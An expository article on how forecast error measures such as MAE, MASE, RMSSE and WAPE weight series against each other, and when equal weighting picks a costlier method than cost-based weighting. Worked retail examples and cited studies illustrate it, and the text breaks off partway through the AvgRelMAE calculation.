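# Choosing forecast error measures for decisions: equal weighting of series or weighting by cost

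## What do MAE, MASE and related measures compute when there are many series?

A forecast error measure is a formula that condenses the gaps between forecasts and outcomes into one number. Forecasters often choose a method by running several on the same past data and keeping the one with the lowest score. When they forecast a single quantity, such as one town's electricity demand, the score depends only on that quantity's errors. Shops, hospitals and power companies forecast thousands of quantities at once and seldom pick a method for each. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, observed that organisations often rely on one method for a given type of data. In their example, a company finds that Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, a standard method that tracks level, trend and season, is accurate for most of its series, so it uses the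 method for its cash-flow forecasts. A score for the whole collection has to weigh errors in one quantity against errors in another, and formulas differ a good deal in the weights they give.

### Two steps from errors to a score

A *series* is one quantity recorded over time, such as the cartons of milk a shop sells each day. The *forecast origin* is the last day with known data, and the *forecast horizon* is how far beyond it the forecasts reach. To test a method, the forecaster holds back the most recent data, the *test period*, lets the method learn from the earlier data only, and compares its forecasts with what happened. The *forecast error* is the difference between forecast and outcome on one day. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes two ways to run the test. The forecaster can forecast everything from one fixed origin, or move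 the origin forward step by step and collect errors from several test periods.

Either way, a score reduces the errors in two steps. It summarises the errors within each series as one figure, then combines the figures across the m series. Some ways of combining them can mislead. Hewamalage and colleagues warn, for instance, about the geometric mean, which multiplies the m figures together and takes the m-th root. Under it, a method that forecasts one series perfectly gets a total of zero, however badly it does on the others. Averaging each method's rank on every series hides how large the errors are, so a method that wins narrowly on almost every series and fails drastically on one still comes out on top.

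### Two products, three days

Suppose a shop sells milk and jars of capers, and we compare two forecasting methods, X and Y, over a three-day test period.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, cartons sold | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| Milk, forecast of X | 104 | 104 | 95 |
| Milk, forecast of Y | 102 | 106 | 108 |
| Capers, jars sold | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Capers, forecast of X | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Capers, forecast of Y | 5 | 4 | 4 |

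The *mean absolute error* (MAE) of a series is the average size of its misses, with the plus and minus signs dropped. For series i with h test periods:

MAE_i = (|error 1| + |error 2| + … + |error h|) / h

Method X misses milk by 4, 6 and 5 cartons, so its MAE_i for milk is 5; for capers it is 2. Method Y scores 8 on milk and 1 on capers. The MAE over both products is the plain average of the two figures, 3.5 for X and 4.5 for Y, and X wins. (Averaging all six misses directly gives the same result, because both series have three test days. If the series had test periods of unequal length, the direct average would favour the longer ones.)

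MASE, the *mean absolute scaled error*, needs a yardstick from the past. The simplest forecast anyone can make is "same as last period", and forecasters call it the naive forecast. The *naive scale* Q_i is the average absolute error that this forecast made on the history of series i, before the test period began:

Q_i = average of |value today − value yesterday| over the history of series i

Suppose the shop's last five days of sales were 100, 110, 95, 105 and 100 cartons of milk, and 4, 5, 3, 4 and 4 jars of capers. Milk sales changed by 10, 15, 10 and 5 cartons from one day to the next, so their naive scale, the average change, is 10. Caper sales changed by 1, 2, 1 and 0 jars, so their naive scale is 1. If sales follow a weekly pattern, it makes more sense to compute the scale by comparing each day with the same weekday a week earlier.

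Dividing a method's MAE on a series by that series' naive scale gives the *relative error*, and MASE is the plain average of the relative errors:

r_i = MAE_i / Q_i

MASE = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m) / m

X has relative errors of 0.5 on milk and 2 on capers, so its MASE is 1.25. Y has relative errors of 0.8 and 1, so its MASE is 0.90. Y now ranks ahead of X, although the forecasts and sales are the same.

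RMSSE, the *root mean squared scaled error*, follows the same plan with squared errors. It squares the misses in the test period, averages them, divides by the average squared miss of the naive forecast on the history, and takes the square root:

RMSSE_i = √(mean squared error of the method / mean squared error of the naive forecast on the history)

Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. Y's forecasts for milk are off by 2, 4 and 18 cartons, and the 18 raises its RMSSE on milk to 1.01, although its relative error there is only 0.8. The average RMSSE over both products is 1.06 for X and 0.91 for Y. The organisers of the M5 sales competition also used RMSSE for each series, but weighted the series by dollar sales rather than equally.

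The choice between absolute and squared errors also changes which forecast scores best. Forecasting the median of the possible outcomes gives the smallest expected absolute error, while forecasting their mean gives the smallest expected squared error. For a product that sells nothing on most days, the median is zero. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives the example of products that sell 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units a day on average. For all of them, forecasting zero every day gives the lowest expected MAE, but that forecast is useless for deciding how much to stock. MASE and WAPE have the same problem because they are multiples of MAE within a series.

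### Pooled WAPE and averaged WAPE

Managers like percentages, and the *weighted absolute percentage error* (WAPE) supplies one. In its pooled form it adds up all absolute errors in all series and divides by all actual volume:

pooled WAPE = sum of all absolute errors / sum of all actual values

Over the three days the shop sold 300 cartons and 12 jars, 312 items in all. X's misses add up to 21 items and Y's to 27, so the pooled WAPE is 6.7% for X and 8.7% for Y. The divisor, 312, is the same for every method on the same test data, so pooled WAPE always ranks methods exactly as MAE over all test rows does. Gu, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the underlying identity in *FARE*, a paper on retail sales forecasting: MAE equals WAPE times the mean sales on the same targets. The shop's mean sales are 52 items per product per day, so X's MAE is 52 times 6.7%, or 3.5 items.

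The name WAPE is also often used for a different statistic, which averages the WAPEs of the individual series. X misses milk by 5% of volume and capers by 50%, for an average of 27.5%; Y misses them by 8% and 25%, for an average of 16.5%. The ranking changes again because the 12 jars now count as much as the 300 cartons. In *Phorecaster 365*, a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) warn against confusing the two statistics and ask for both, because an average over series describes a typical series, while the pooled figure measures total error relative to total volume. Hewamalage and colleagues use "WAPE" only for the ratio within one series and call the pooled version "normalised deviation", while the textbook chapter calls it wMAPE, so anyone comparing published WAPE figures has to check the formula first.

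| Measure over both products | Method X | Method Y | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 3.5 | 4.5 | X |
| Pooled WAPE | 6.7% | 8.7% | X |
| Averaged WAPE | 27.5% | 16.5% | Y |
| MASE | 1.25 | 0.90 | Y |
| RMSSE, averaged | 1.06 | 0.91 | Y |

### Why Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE

When MAE is averaged over many series, the ranking of forecasts can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose the shopkeeper counts milk in crates of ten instead of cartons. The forecasts are the same, but the errors on milk shrink to a tenth, and the MAE over both products becomes 1.25 for X and 0.90 for Y, which reverses their ranking. If a collection mixes cartons, kilograms and euros, the average has no meaning at all. The MAEs with milk counted in crates equal the two MASE scores because milk's naive scale is ten cartons, or one crate, and the capers' naive scale is one jar. MASE is the MAE after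 each series is measured in its own unit, the size of its ordinary day-to-day movement.

Before MASE, the usual remedy was to divide each error by the actual value and average the percentages, a measure called MAPE. It was the main measure of the M-competition of 1982, the first in a line of large forecasting contests. MAPE is undefined when an actual value is zero, and values near zero produce enormous percentages. The measure also favors low forecasts. The textbook chapter illustrates this with a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5. Always forecasting 3.5 gives a long-run MAPE of 71%, while forecasting 3 gives 61% and forecasting 2 gives 52%, because large percentage errors come mostly from low rolls.

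*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) reviewed the measures used in the M-competition and the M3-competition of 2000, recommended none of them, and proposed MASE instead. It tested the measures on three ordinary series: one from M3, the monthly stock returns of the Walt Disney Corporation, and the monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers. Each series was forecast with four simple methods, including the historical average and the naive forecast. The Disney and lubricant series contain exact zeros, which make percentage errors infinite or undefined. The M3 series contains consecutive observations with the same value. The naive forecast has zero error there, so any measure that divides a method's error by the naive error *of the same period* divides by zero. Of the measures compared, only MASE gave usable values for all three series.

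This is because the denominator, Q_i, is an average over the whole history, so it equals zero only if the series never changed. Using the history also makes the naive scale available even when the test consists of a single forecast, whereas a ratio of two errors from the test period needs several forecasts of the same series to be stable.

Hyndman and Koehler then applied MASE to the M3 data. They scaled the errors of four methods by each series' one-step naive error on its history, averaged the results over all the series, and plotted the average for each horizon. A value of 2 means that the forecast errors were, on average, about twice the size of the naive forecast's past one-step errors. The example showed that a large and mixed collection of series can be put on a single, readable scale, which the older measures could not do reliably. The example was not meant to settle whether every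 series should count equally, since a forecasting contest involves no stocking decisions.

A method can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive forecast over the test period, because the numerator may include errors from forecasts many months ahead, while the denominator includes only errors from the easier task of forecasting one step ahead. Athanasopoulos and colleagues, whose results the textbook chapter cites, found MASE values of 1.38 for monthly, 1.43 for quarterly and 2.28 for yearly data with good methods. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend using the error of a naive forecast over the same horizon as the denominator, though they concede that this is harder to compute and explain.

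### From errors to costs

A forecast error costs money only once somebody has acted on the forecast. The *decision* is what they choose to do, such as how many cartons to order or how many nurses to put on a shift. The *downstream cost* is what that decision turns out to cost once the actual figure is known.

Suppose the shopkeeper buys milk at 70 cents a carton, sells it at a euro, throws away unsold cartons at closing time, and orders exactly the forecast amount. Each surplus carton loses 70 cents and each missed sale loses 30 cents of profit. With method X, the shop has 4 cartons too many on the first day, 6 too few on the second and 5 too many on the third, which costs €8.10. Method Y costs €15.20 over the three days, of which €12.60 comes from 18 spoiled cartons on the third. Pinball loss can handle these unequal costs because it has separate rates for forecasts that are too high and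 too low.

The cost of acting on a forecast also depends on things that no error measure contains. Kazemzadeh and Naderi list lead times, existing stock, expiry dates, service policies and capacity. If the dairy delivers only full crates of ten, and the shopkeeper rounds to the nearest crate, the first day's forecasts of 104 and 102 both lead to an order of ten crates, so the difference between them affects MAE but not cost.

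A surplus jar of capers can be sold next week, so errors on capers cost the shopkeeper almost nothing, and MAE, which milk dominates, is a good basis for choosing a forecast. But if the slow seller were a medicine that four patients a day depend on, it might matter far more than anything else in the shop. Hewamalage and colleagues accept that letting large series dominate can be a valid aim, because those may be the ones the business cares about. The textbook chapter instead emphasizes that a slow-moving product may be equally or more important.

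MAE gives every unit of error the same weight, in whatever unit the data are recorded. MASE divides each series' errors by a measure of how much that series fluctuated in the past. Neither formula accounts for the 70 cents, the shelf life or the patient, so whoever compares the methods has to decide how much each series' errors should count.

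## When does equal weighting choose a method that costs more?

MAE, MASE and the two forms of WAPE all multiply each series' MAE by some number and add up the products:

score = w_1 × MAE_1 + w_2 × MAE_2 + … + w_m × MAE_m

The *implicit weight* of series i, w_i, is the amount by which the score rises if the forecasts for that series miss by one more unit per period. It is 1/Q_i in MASE and 1 in MAE. Pooled WAPE also gives all series the same weight if their test periods are equally long, while averaging the series' own WAPEs gives each series a weight of 1 divided by its mean volume in the test period. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant, such as 1 divided by the number of series, changes the score but not the order of the methods, so the order depends only on the ratios between the weights.

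Costs take the same form under two conditions. One more unit of error in series i must cost the same amount, c_i, however large the miss already is, and a forecast that is too high must cost as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The shopkeeper's milk, where waste costs more than a missed sale, breaks the second condition, and costs of that kind need other measures. Where both conditions hold, acting on the forecasts costs, on average per period,

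cost = c_1 × MAE_1 + c_2 × MAE_2 + … + c_m × MAE_m

This sum is the cost-weighted MAE. A measure is certain to rank methods by cost only if its implicit weights are proportional to the unit costs. MAE meets that requirement when a unit of error costs the same in every series. MASE meets it when c_i is proportional to 1/Q_i, so that a unit of error costs less in series where sales fluctuate more. For example, if sales of screws typically change by 100 a day and sales of power drills by 1, an error of one screw must cost a hundredth as much as an error of one drill. That might be roughly true in a hardware shop, but it isn't in a supermarket, where milk far outsells capers at a similar price.

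### One large series and four small ones

Suppose a company forecasts one large series and four small ones, and has two methods to choose from. Method A does better on the large series, and method B does better on the small ones.

| | Large series | Each small series |
|---|---|---|
| Naive scale Q_i | 100 | 1 |
| MAE of A | 60 | 0.9 |
| MAE of B | 90 | 0.5 |
| Relative error of A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Relative error of B | 0.9 | 0.5 |

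The measures order the two methods differently, and so do the costs, depending on what an error in the small series costs.

| | Method A | Method B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | 0.84 | 0.58 | B |
| MAE | 12.72 | 18.4 | A |
| Cost, if every unit of error costs 1 | 63.6 | 92 | A |
| Cost, if a unit costs 50 in the small series and 1 in the large one | 240 | 190 | B |

Switching from A to B adds 30 units of error in the large series and removes 0.4 in each of the four small ones, or 1.6 in total. The switch saves money only if a unit of error in a small series costs more than 30/1.6 = 18.75 times as much as a unit in the large one. MAE weights the units equally, so a company using it picks A. MASE weights a small-series unit 100 times as heavily, because the naive scales are 1 and 100, so a company using it picks B. If the true cost ratio is 5, B is the more expensive method. If the ratio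 is 50, A is more expensive.

A company rarely knows its unit costs well, but it may only need to judge whether a missed unit of a slow seller costs more or less than about 19 missed units of the fast seller. This is much easier than estimating either cost.

MASE led to the cheaper method at a cost ratio of 50 even though the ratio between its own weights was 100, but with some other pairs of methods it would lead to the more expensive one. Suppose method C has 70 more units of error than A in the large series and one unit less in the small series taken together. Its relative errors add up to 0.3 less than A's (0.7 more on the large series, 1 less on the small ones), so it has the lower MASE, but at a true ratio of 50 it costs 20 more. For any measure, if the ratio between two implicit weights differs from the ratio between the two unit costs, some pair of methods trades errors at a rate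 between the two, and the measure ranks that pair in the wrong order. The weights must therefore be proportional to the costs to rank every pair correctly, and a rough match is enough only for some comparisons.

Practical advice tends to offer the two ends of the range. AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series*, the metrics guide for a software library that fits and selects models automatically, recommends MAE or WAPE to users who care more about series with large values, and MASE or RMSSE to users who care equally about all series. In the five-series case, these options fix the ratio at 1 or at 100. The library uses the chosen metric to tune its models and decide how to combine them, as well as to rank them. It also accepts metrics that users write themselves, so a user who has estimates of unit costs can take the guide's sample code for MASE and multiply by c_i instead of dividing by the naive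 scale.

### The weight that makes a scaled error match cost

Some organisations want to keep a scaled error and add weights of their own. Say the weight on the relative error of series i is k_i. Since r_i is MAE_i divided by Q_i, the implicit weight on MAE_i is k_i/Q_i. That equals the unit cost only if

k_i = c_i × Q_i

The product c_i × Q_i, written v_i from here on, has a plain meaning. It is what the naive forecast's typical past miss in series i would cost. Dividing the weighted sum by the total of all v_i gives a score that reads much like MASE:

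cost-weighted scaled error = (v_1 × r_1 + … + v_m × r_m) / (v_1 + … + v_m)

With a unit cost of 50 in the small series, v is 100 for the large series and 50 for each of the four small ones, 300 in total. A method's score is its cost divided by what errors of the naive forecast's past size would cost, so A scores 240/300 = 0.80 and B scores 190/300 = 0.63. The large series has a third of the total weight, compared with 100/104, or 96%, when the unit cost is 1 everywhere. Under MASE it has 20% in both cases.

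A weight on MAE is therefore a price per unit, whereas a weight on a relative error is a price per typical miss by the naive forecast, and the two are easy to confuse. In their guide for data scientists, Hewamalage and colleagues warn that when two series of different scale get the same weight in a weighted MAE, the larger one still has more influence, so the weights have to allow for scale. The opposite mistake is to put a unit price on a relative error. The guide also describes a grocery forecasting contest with data from the Ecuadorian chain Corporación Favorita, in which perishable items had a weight of 1.25 and everything else 1.00. The contest used squared logarithmic errors, which are roughly squared relative errors. For the same percentage miss, a perishable that sells 5 units a day thus counted 25% more than a shelf-stable product that sells 500. If the organisers meant that a spoiled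 unit costs 25% more than an unsold tin, those weights did not express it.

### The covariance condition

The five series show that the order can reverse. A short identity shows when it does, for any number of series and any two methods. Call d_i the gap in relative error, r_i of A minus r_i of B, which is positive where B does better. The average of d_i is the difference between the two MASE scores. The difference in cost is the sum of v_i × d_i, because multiplying the gap in relative error by Q_i gives back the gap in MAE, and multiplying that by c_i gives money. For any two lists of numbers, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

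mean(v × d) = mean(v) × mean(d) + cov(v, d)

The covariance is the average of (v_i − mean v) × (d_i − mean d). It is negative when B tends to do worse, relative to A, in the series with more money at stake. The left side has the same sign as the cost difference, and mean(d) has the same sign as the MASE difference. Since v is positive, these signs can differ only if the covariance has the opposite sign to mean(d) and is larger in absolute value than mean(v) × mean(d).

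In the five-series example d is −0.3 for the large series and 0.4 for each small one, so mean(d) is 0.26 whatever the costs.

| Unit cost in the small series (1 in the large one) | 1 | 18.75 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean(v) | 20.8 | 35 | 60 |
| mean(v) × mean(d) | 5.41 | 9.10 | 15.60 |
| cov(v, d) | −11.09 | −9.10 | −5.60 |
| Sum | −5.68 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Cost of A minus cost of B (five times the sum) | −28.4 | 0 | 50 |

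The covariance is negative in every column, so B's lead in MASE overstates its advantage in cost. The covariance outweighs that lead only when the small series cost less than 18.75 times as much per unit as the large series.

The cost comparison is a weighted average of the d_i, in which each series has weight v_i/(sum of v). If the large series has weight s, the average is −0.3 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s), which is zero at s = 4/7. Method A therefore costs less when the large series has more than 4/7, or about 57%, of the total v.

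Several situations rule out a reversal:

- One method has the smaller error in every series. All the d_i then have the same sign, and so does any weighted average of them.
- The v_i are all equal. The covariance is zero, and MASE is proportional to cost.
- The method with the lower MASE has its biggest relative advantage where the most money is at stake. The covariance then adds to its lead.
- The v_i differ too little. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so no reversal can occur if the standard deviation of v divided by its mean is smaller than the size of mean(d) divided by the standard deviation of d.

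The last test doesn't require knowing which series favour which method, only how much v varies across series. In the example, the limit is 0.26/0.28 = 0.93. The relative spread of v is 1.90 when every unit costs 1, so a reversal is possible, and 0.33 when small-series units cost 50, so it is not. The formula also shows that if two methods have nearly the same MASE, mean(d) is near zero and a slight covariance determines which method is cheaper.

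In comparisons of real forecasting models, equal weighting is safe in some cases and unsafe in others. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) compares LightGBM, a widely used method built from many small decision trees, with a neural network that carries a state for each item forward under the planned prices and promotions. It reports scores on nine retail data sets separately for fast lines, the items that together make 80% of unit sales, and for the remaining slow lines. On four of the nine data sets, the model that was better on the fast lines was worse on the slow ones. On the M5 data, LightGBM scored 0.700 against the network's 0.717 on the fast lines, where lower is better, and 0.748 against 0.735 on the slow ones. In such cases, the choice between the two models depends on how much the fast lines matter.

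A plain average of the two models' forecasts scored 0.662 on the fast lines and 0.702 on the slow ones, better than either model on both groups, and it did so on seven of the nine data sets. The case for replacing a single model with the average therefore does not depend on how fast and slow lines are weighted against each other. The average could still do worse on some items, because each group score combines several series and already weights them by sales.

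### Why revenue weights overshoot

Unit costs are hard to estimate, but every retailer knows its revenue, so weighting by dollar sales, as the M5 competition did, is an obvious substitute for weighting by cost. The organisers calculated dollar sales by multiplying the units sold in the last 28 days before the test period by their prices. They split the total weight equally over the 12 levels at which the competition scored sales, from single items in single shops up to the whole company (Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues, 2021, *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*).

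The weight that matches cost is unit cost times naive scale. Weighting by revenue, which is price times volume, replaces unit cost with price and naive scale with volume. The first substitution is defensible where margins and write-offs are roughly proportional to price, though it fails for the medicine that four patients depend on. The second is the more serious error, because day-to-day changes in sales usually grow more slowly than sales do.

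If customers arrive independently and at a steady average rate, daily sales follow a *Poisson distribution*, a standard model for counts in which the variance equals the mean. The naive scale, which is the typical change from one day to the next, then grows with the square root of the mean and is roughly 1.13 times that root for all but the slowest sellers. It is 2.2 for a product with mean sales of 4 a day and 11.3 for one with mean sales of 100, so the fast seller sells 25 times as much but fluctuates only about 5 times as much. Suppose both products have the same price and a unit of error costs the same in both. The table gives the weight of a unit of error in the fast seller relative to one in the slow seller.

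| Measure | Weight of a unit of error in the fast seller (slow seller = 1) |
|---|---|
| Cost, MAE, pooled WAPE | 1 |
| Averaged WAPE | 0.04 |
| MASE | 0.2 |
| MASE with revenue weights | 4.9 |
| MAE with revenue weights | 25 |

Equal weights give the fast seller a fifth of its correct weight, and revenue weights give it nearly five times its correct weight. The result is the same with the M5 measure's squared errors, because the corresponding naive figures, 2.8 and 14.1, also differ by a factor of five.

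The effect is strong enough to pick the more expensive method in the five-series example. With Poisson sales, a product with a naive scale of 100 sells about 7,900 units a day, and one with a naive scale of 1 sells just under one. If the small products are 50 times as expensive and the cost of an error is proportional to price, the large series brings in about 98% of revenue but accounts for only a third of the total v. Weighting the relative errors by revenue gives A a score of 0.61 and B a score of 0.89, which favors A, even though A costs 240 and B costs 190. Unweighted MASE correctly picks B here.

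*M5 Competition Uncertainty* (2021), a paper on forecasting the full distribution of the M5 sales, treats the sales as *overdispersed*, meaning that their variance exceeds their mean, whereas the Poisson model makes the two equal. Part of the reason is that a product that is out of stock or misplaced in the shop records zero sales even when people want it. If the variance grows faster than the mean from product to product, the naive scale grows faster than the square root of mean sales. Many M5 entrants trained their models with the Tweedie family, a set of distributions whose variance is proportional to the mean raised to some power, here between 1 and 2. With a power of 1.5, a product that sells 25 times as much as another has a naive scale about 11 times as large, and revenue weights overstate the faster seller by a factor of 2.2, compared with 5 under the Poisson model. The overstatement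 disappears only at a power of 2, where a product that sells twice as much also fluctuates twice as much.

The square-root rule also fails for very slow sellers. If a shop sells 0.05 units of a product per day, the change from one day to the next is nearly always 0 or 1, and the Poisson naive scale is 0.095. At 0.1 units per day, the scale is 0.18. Because the scale almost doubles when sales double, revenue weights are nearly right for comparing one very slow seller with another. They are wrong for comparing slow sellers with fast ones, and that comparison usually decides the ranking.

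The remedy is to weight errors in units by price alone, which gives an error in dollars. In a simulation of category plans, Iyer and Dabbeeru multiply each absolute error by the average price before the test period, sum the results and divide by sales in dollars. This is a cost-weighted MAE, expressed as a percentage of revenue, with price standing in for unit cost. In their M5 study, Hewamalage and colleagues also favour a price-weighted MAE over price-weighted scaled errors, because it can be read as an error in dollars. However, their printed formula multiplies each series' MAE by its share of dollar sales, not by its price. This counts volume twice, in the size of the errors and in the weight, and in the example of the two products a unit of error in the fast seller counts 25 times as much as one in the slow seller.

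### How concentrated are real data?

Equal weights do little harm if all series have similar stakes, but retail series seldom do. Iyer and Dabbeeru measured the share of items that makes up 80% of unit sales over a year. It is 11% to 21% in six product categories of Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain with records from 1989 to 1997, 37% in the M5 data, and 42% in a set of sales from Corporación Favorita. Favorita's sales are probably more concentrated than that figure suggests, because the data set contains only items that sold in all ten of the chain's busiest shops. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers 863 perishable products from a Chinese online grocer, and 20% of them account for 51.8% of transactions.

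These are shares of sales, and the relevant share is that of v. A rough conversion is possible if unit costs are equal, sales within each group are about equal, and the naive scale grows with the square root of sales. If a fraction p of the items makes a fraction q of the sales, their share of v is

√(p × q) / (√(p × q) + √((1 − p) × (1 − q)))

| Top sellers in | Weight under MASE (share of items) | Weight that matches cost (estimate) | Weight by sales |
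|---|---|---|---|
| Dominick's soft drinks | 11% | 41% | 80% |
| Dominick's bottled juice | 21% | 51% | 80% |
| M5 | 37% | 61% | 80% |
| Corporación Favorita | 42% | 63% | 80% |
| Chinese online grocer | 20% | 34% | 52% |

In all five cases, the weight that matches cost lies well between the other two. If the five-series trade-off between methods A and B held for the M5 items, B would do better under MASE, but A would cost less. B does worse than A by 0.3 on the fast sellers and better by 0.4 on the rest, so A does better overall when the fast sellers carry more than 57% of the weight. They carry 37% under MASE and about 61% under the estimated cost weights.

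The imbalance is greater for single items in single shops, the level at which stores place orders. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) sorts the 30,490 M5 series at that level by how often the product sells and how much the quantities vary. It classes 22,206 as intermittent, meaning that the product sells on fewer than three days in four, in fairly steady quantities. Another 5,359 are lumpy, with similar gaps between sales but more erratic quantities. Together these groups make up 90% of the series, so an unweighted MASE over all the series mainly measures accuracy on products that sell infrequently. That could still be the right emphasis. Wang and colleagues describe demand for the rarely sold perishables in their data as sparse yet critical, and a grocer that throws away most of its stock of these products may lose more per unit on them than on staples.

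Other companies deliberately give high-volume series more weight. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) use pooled WAPE as the main measure for *ReasonCast*, a forecasting system from Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall group, because it puts more emphasis on high-volume observations. This choice matches cost if a unit of error costs about the same in each of their 15,696 product categories. Averaging scores can unintentionally introduce other weights, however. For categories that big sales events barely affect, ReasonCast has a lower WAPE than a competing model, PatchTST (9.71% against 9.91%), but a higher MAE (215.6 against 214.3). The two measures would rank the models the same way if both were pooled over the same observations. The most likely explanation is that the published figures average the scores of several sales events, which gives errors in the quieter events extra weight.

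Computing workloads are far more concentrated in a few series than grocery sales are. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) analysed the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, using records of eight clusters for May 2019. The top 1% of jobs consumed over 99% of the resources. If a planner forecast each job's use separately and averaged the MASE, 99% of the weight would go to jobs that together use less than 1% of the capacity. An idle processor costs the same whichever job was meant to use it, so the unit cost is the same for every job and v depends only on the naive scale. Under the square-root conversion, the top 1% of jobs would account for about half of v. If fluctuations grew in proportion to job size, they would account for 99%. Even if they account for only half, a method that lowers the relative error by 0.10 on 99 jobs out of 100 and raises it by 0.11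 on the largest would improve MASE by almost 0.10 and still cost more.

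## Does an average MASE give every series an equal say?

In an average over 100 series, each relative error has a weight of 1/100, but a series whose relative error can get larger can move the average further. A perfect forecast lowers a series' relative error to 0, the minimum, which is about one point below a typical value. There is no maximum, and a poor forecast of a series that barely moved in the past can raise its relative error to 20 or even 20 million.

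Suppose a product sells 0.05 units a day, with a naive scale of about 0.095, and a nearby school then buys 2 a day during the test period. A method that forecast zero misses by 2 units a day and has a relative error of 21, while one that forecast half a unit misses by 1.5 and has a relative error of 16. In an average over 100 series, the half-unit forecast lowers MASE by 0.05, as much as lowering the relative error on every series by 0.05.

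### A Danish power series that hardly ever changed

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared thirteen forecasting methods on test data that begin in January 2026. One group contained 47 hourly series from the Danish electricity grid. One of these series was the hydropower output of a price area that has practically no hydropower, and its history was zero except for a single reading of 0.000001.

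The history ran to at most 2,016 hours, and the naive forecast was the same hour on the previous day. One stray reading then makes two of the 1,992 day-to-day changes non-zero, which gives a naive scale of about 0.000000001. Two neural models forecast a small positive output instead of exactly zero, and their relative errors were 400 million and 60 million. Multiplied by the naive scale, those are average misses of only about 0.4 and 0.06 units. Averaged over all 47 series, this one series raised the two models' mean MASE to roughly 8.5 million and 1.3 million. Over the other 46 series, the mean MASE of the thirteen methods lay between 1.05 and 1.44.

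Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped the series under a rule that excludes any series with fewer than three distinct values in its history. But a series with two different stray readings has three distinct values, so it would stay in and could have the same effect.

*This Time is Different* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 2,807 series from the monitoring of software systems, where flat stretches are common. If a series has a naive error of zero in the history or in the test period, the benchmark puts it in a separate group, along with related series from the same database query, and scores that group with plain MAE instead of MASE. Nearly all the models had an MAE of 0.003 or less on that group, so errors that MASE could have made arbitrarily large were close to zero in the units of the data.

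The denominator that Hyndman and Koehler proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* is zero only when a series is constant, but it can still be tiny.

### Short histories make the weights partly random

The naive scale is estimated from past data, and the estimate is poor when the history is short. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared TimesFM-3, a pretrained Google model, with classical methods on 7,200 artificial series generated from nine known processes. For one seasonal process, it used 200 series of 24 monthly observations each. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier leaves only 12 changes to average, and the resulting naive scales had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.33, although the same process produced every series. With 200 observations per series, the coefficient fell to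 0.09.

A coefficient of 0.33 means that two series with identical behaviour can easily have naive scales of 0.67 and 1.33 times the true one. MASE then weights a unit of error in the first about twice as heavily as in the second. The noise also raises the average, because dividing by 0.67 increases an error more than dividing by 1.33 reduces it. The mean of 1/0.67 and 1/1.33 is 1.12.

More data did not help in a second seasonal process, one with a drifting trend. The coefficient stayed between 0.34 and 0.44 at every series length from 24 to 200. Ebrahim and colleagues concluded that the absolute level of MASE is imprecise in such cases. Ratios of two methods' MASEs on the same series are much less affected, since both methods have the same denominator.

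### Why a half and a double do not cancel

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, objected to the averaging itself. They began by rewriting MASE. Forecasters often compute it by dividing every single error by the naive scale of its series and averaging the lot. If series i has n_i errors, its absolute errors add up to n_i × MAE_i. The divisor Q_i is the same for all of them, so the series contributes n_i × r_i to the total, and

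MASE = (n_1 × r_1 + … + n_m × r_m) / (n_1 + … + n_m)

MASE is therefore an arithmetic mean of relative errors, weighted by the number of forecasts. This is a plain average only when all test periods are equally long. Otherwise, a product with 30 test months gets ten times the nominal weight of one with three.

Davydenko and Fildes object that the arithmetic mean of ratios is biased towards overrating the benchmark. Suppose a method halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios 1/2 and 2 average to 1.25, which suggests that the naive forecast is better, although the method gained on one series by the same factor that it lost on the other. This happens because halving an error lowers the sum of ratios by 0.5, while doubling it adds 1. An improvement can lower the sum by at most 1, but a deterioration can raise it by any amount.

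Whether 1.25 is misleading depends on what the errors cost. Suppose a unit of error costs the same in both series. If the naive forecast misses by 10 in each, the method misses by 5 and 20, a total of 25 against 20, so it costs 25% more. If the naive forecast misses by 20 and 5, the method misses by 10 and 10, a total of 20 against 25, so it costs 20% less. The ratios are 1/2 and 2 in both cases, so no average of the ratios alone can give the correct cost comparison for both.

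### AvgRelMAE, step by step

The alternative that Davydenko and Fildes recommend is the *average relative MAE*, or AvgRelMAE, which replaces the arithmetic mean with a geometric one. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, set it out as a procedure:

1. Choose a benchmark method and compute its MAE on each series, over the same test periods as the method under evaluation.
2. Divide the method's MAE by the benchmark's MAE to get a ratio for each series.
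3. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio and multiply it by n_i, the number of forecasts in that series.
4. Add up the results, divide by the total number of forecasts, and undo the logarithm with the exponential function.

The denominator comes from the test period, whereas MASE uses the history. The following calculation is for method X in the shop with milk and capers, with method Y as the benchmark and three test days per product.

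| | Milk | Capers |
|---|---|---|
| MAE of X | 5 | 2 |
| MAE of Y | 8 | 1 |
| Ratio | 0.625 | 2 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | −0.470 | 0.693 |
| Multiplied by 3 forecasts | −1.410 | 2.079 |

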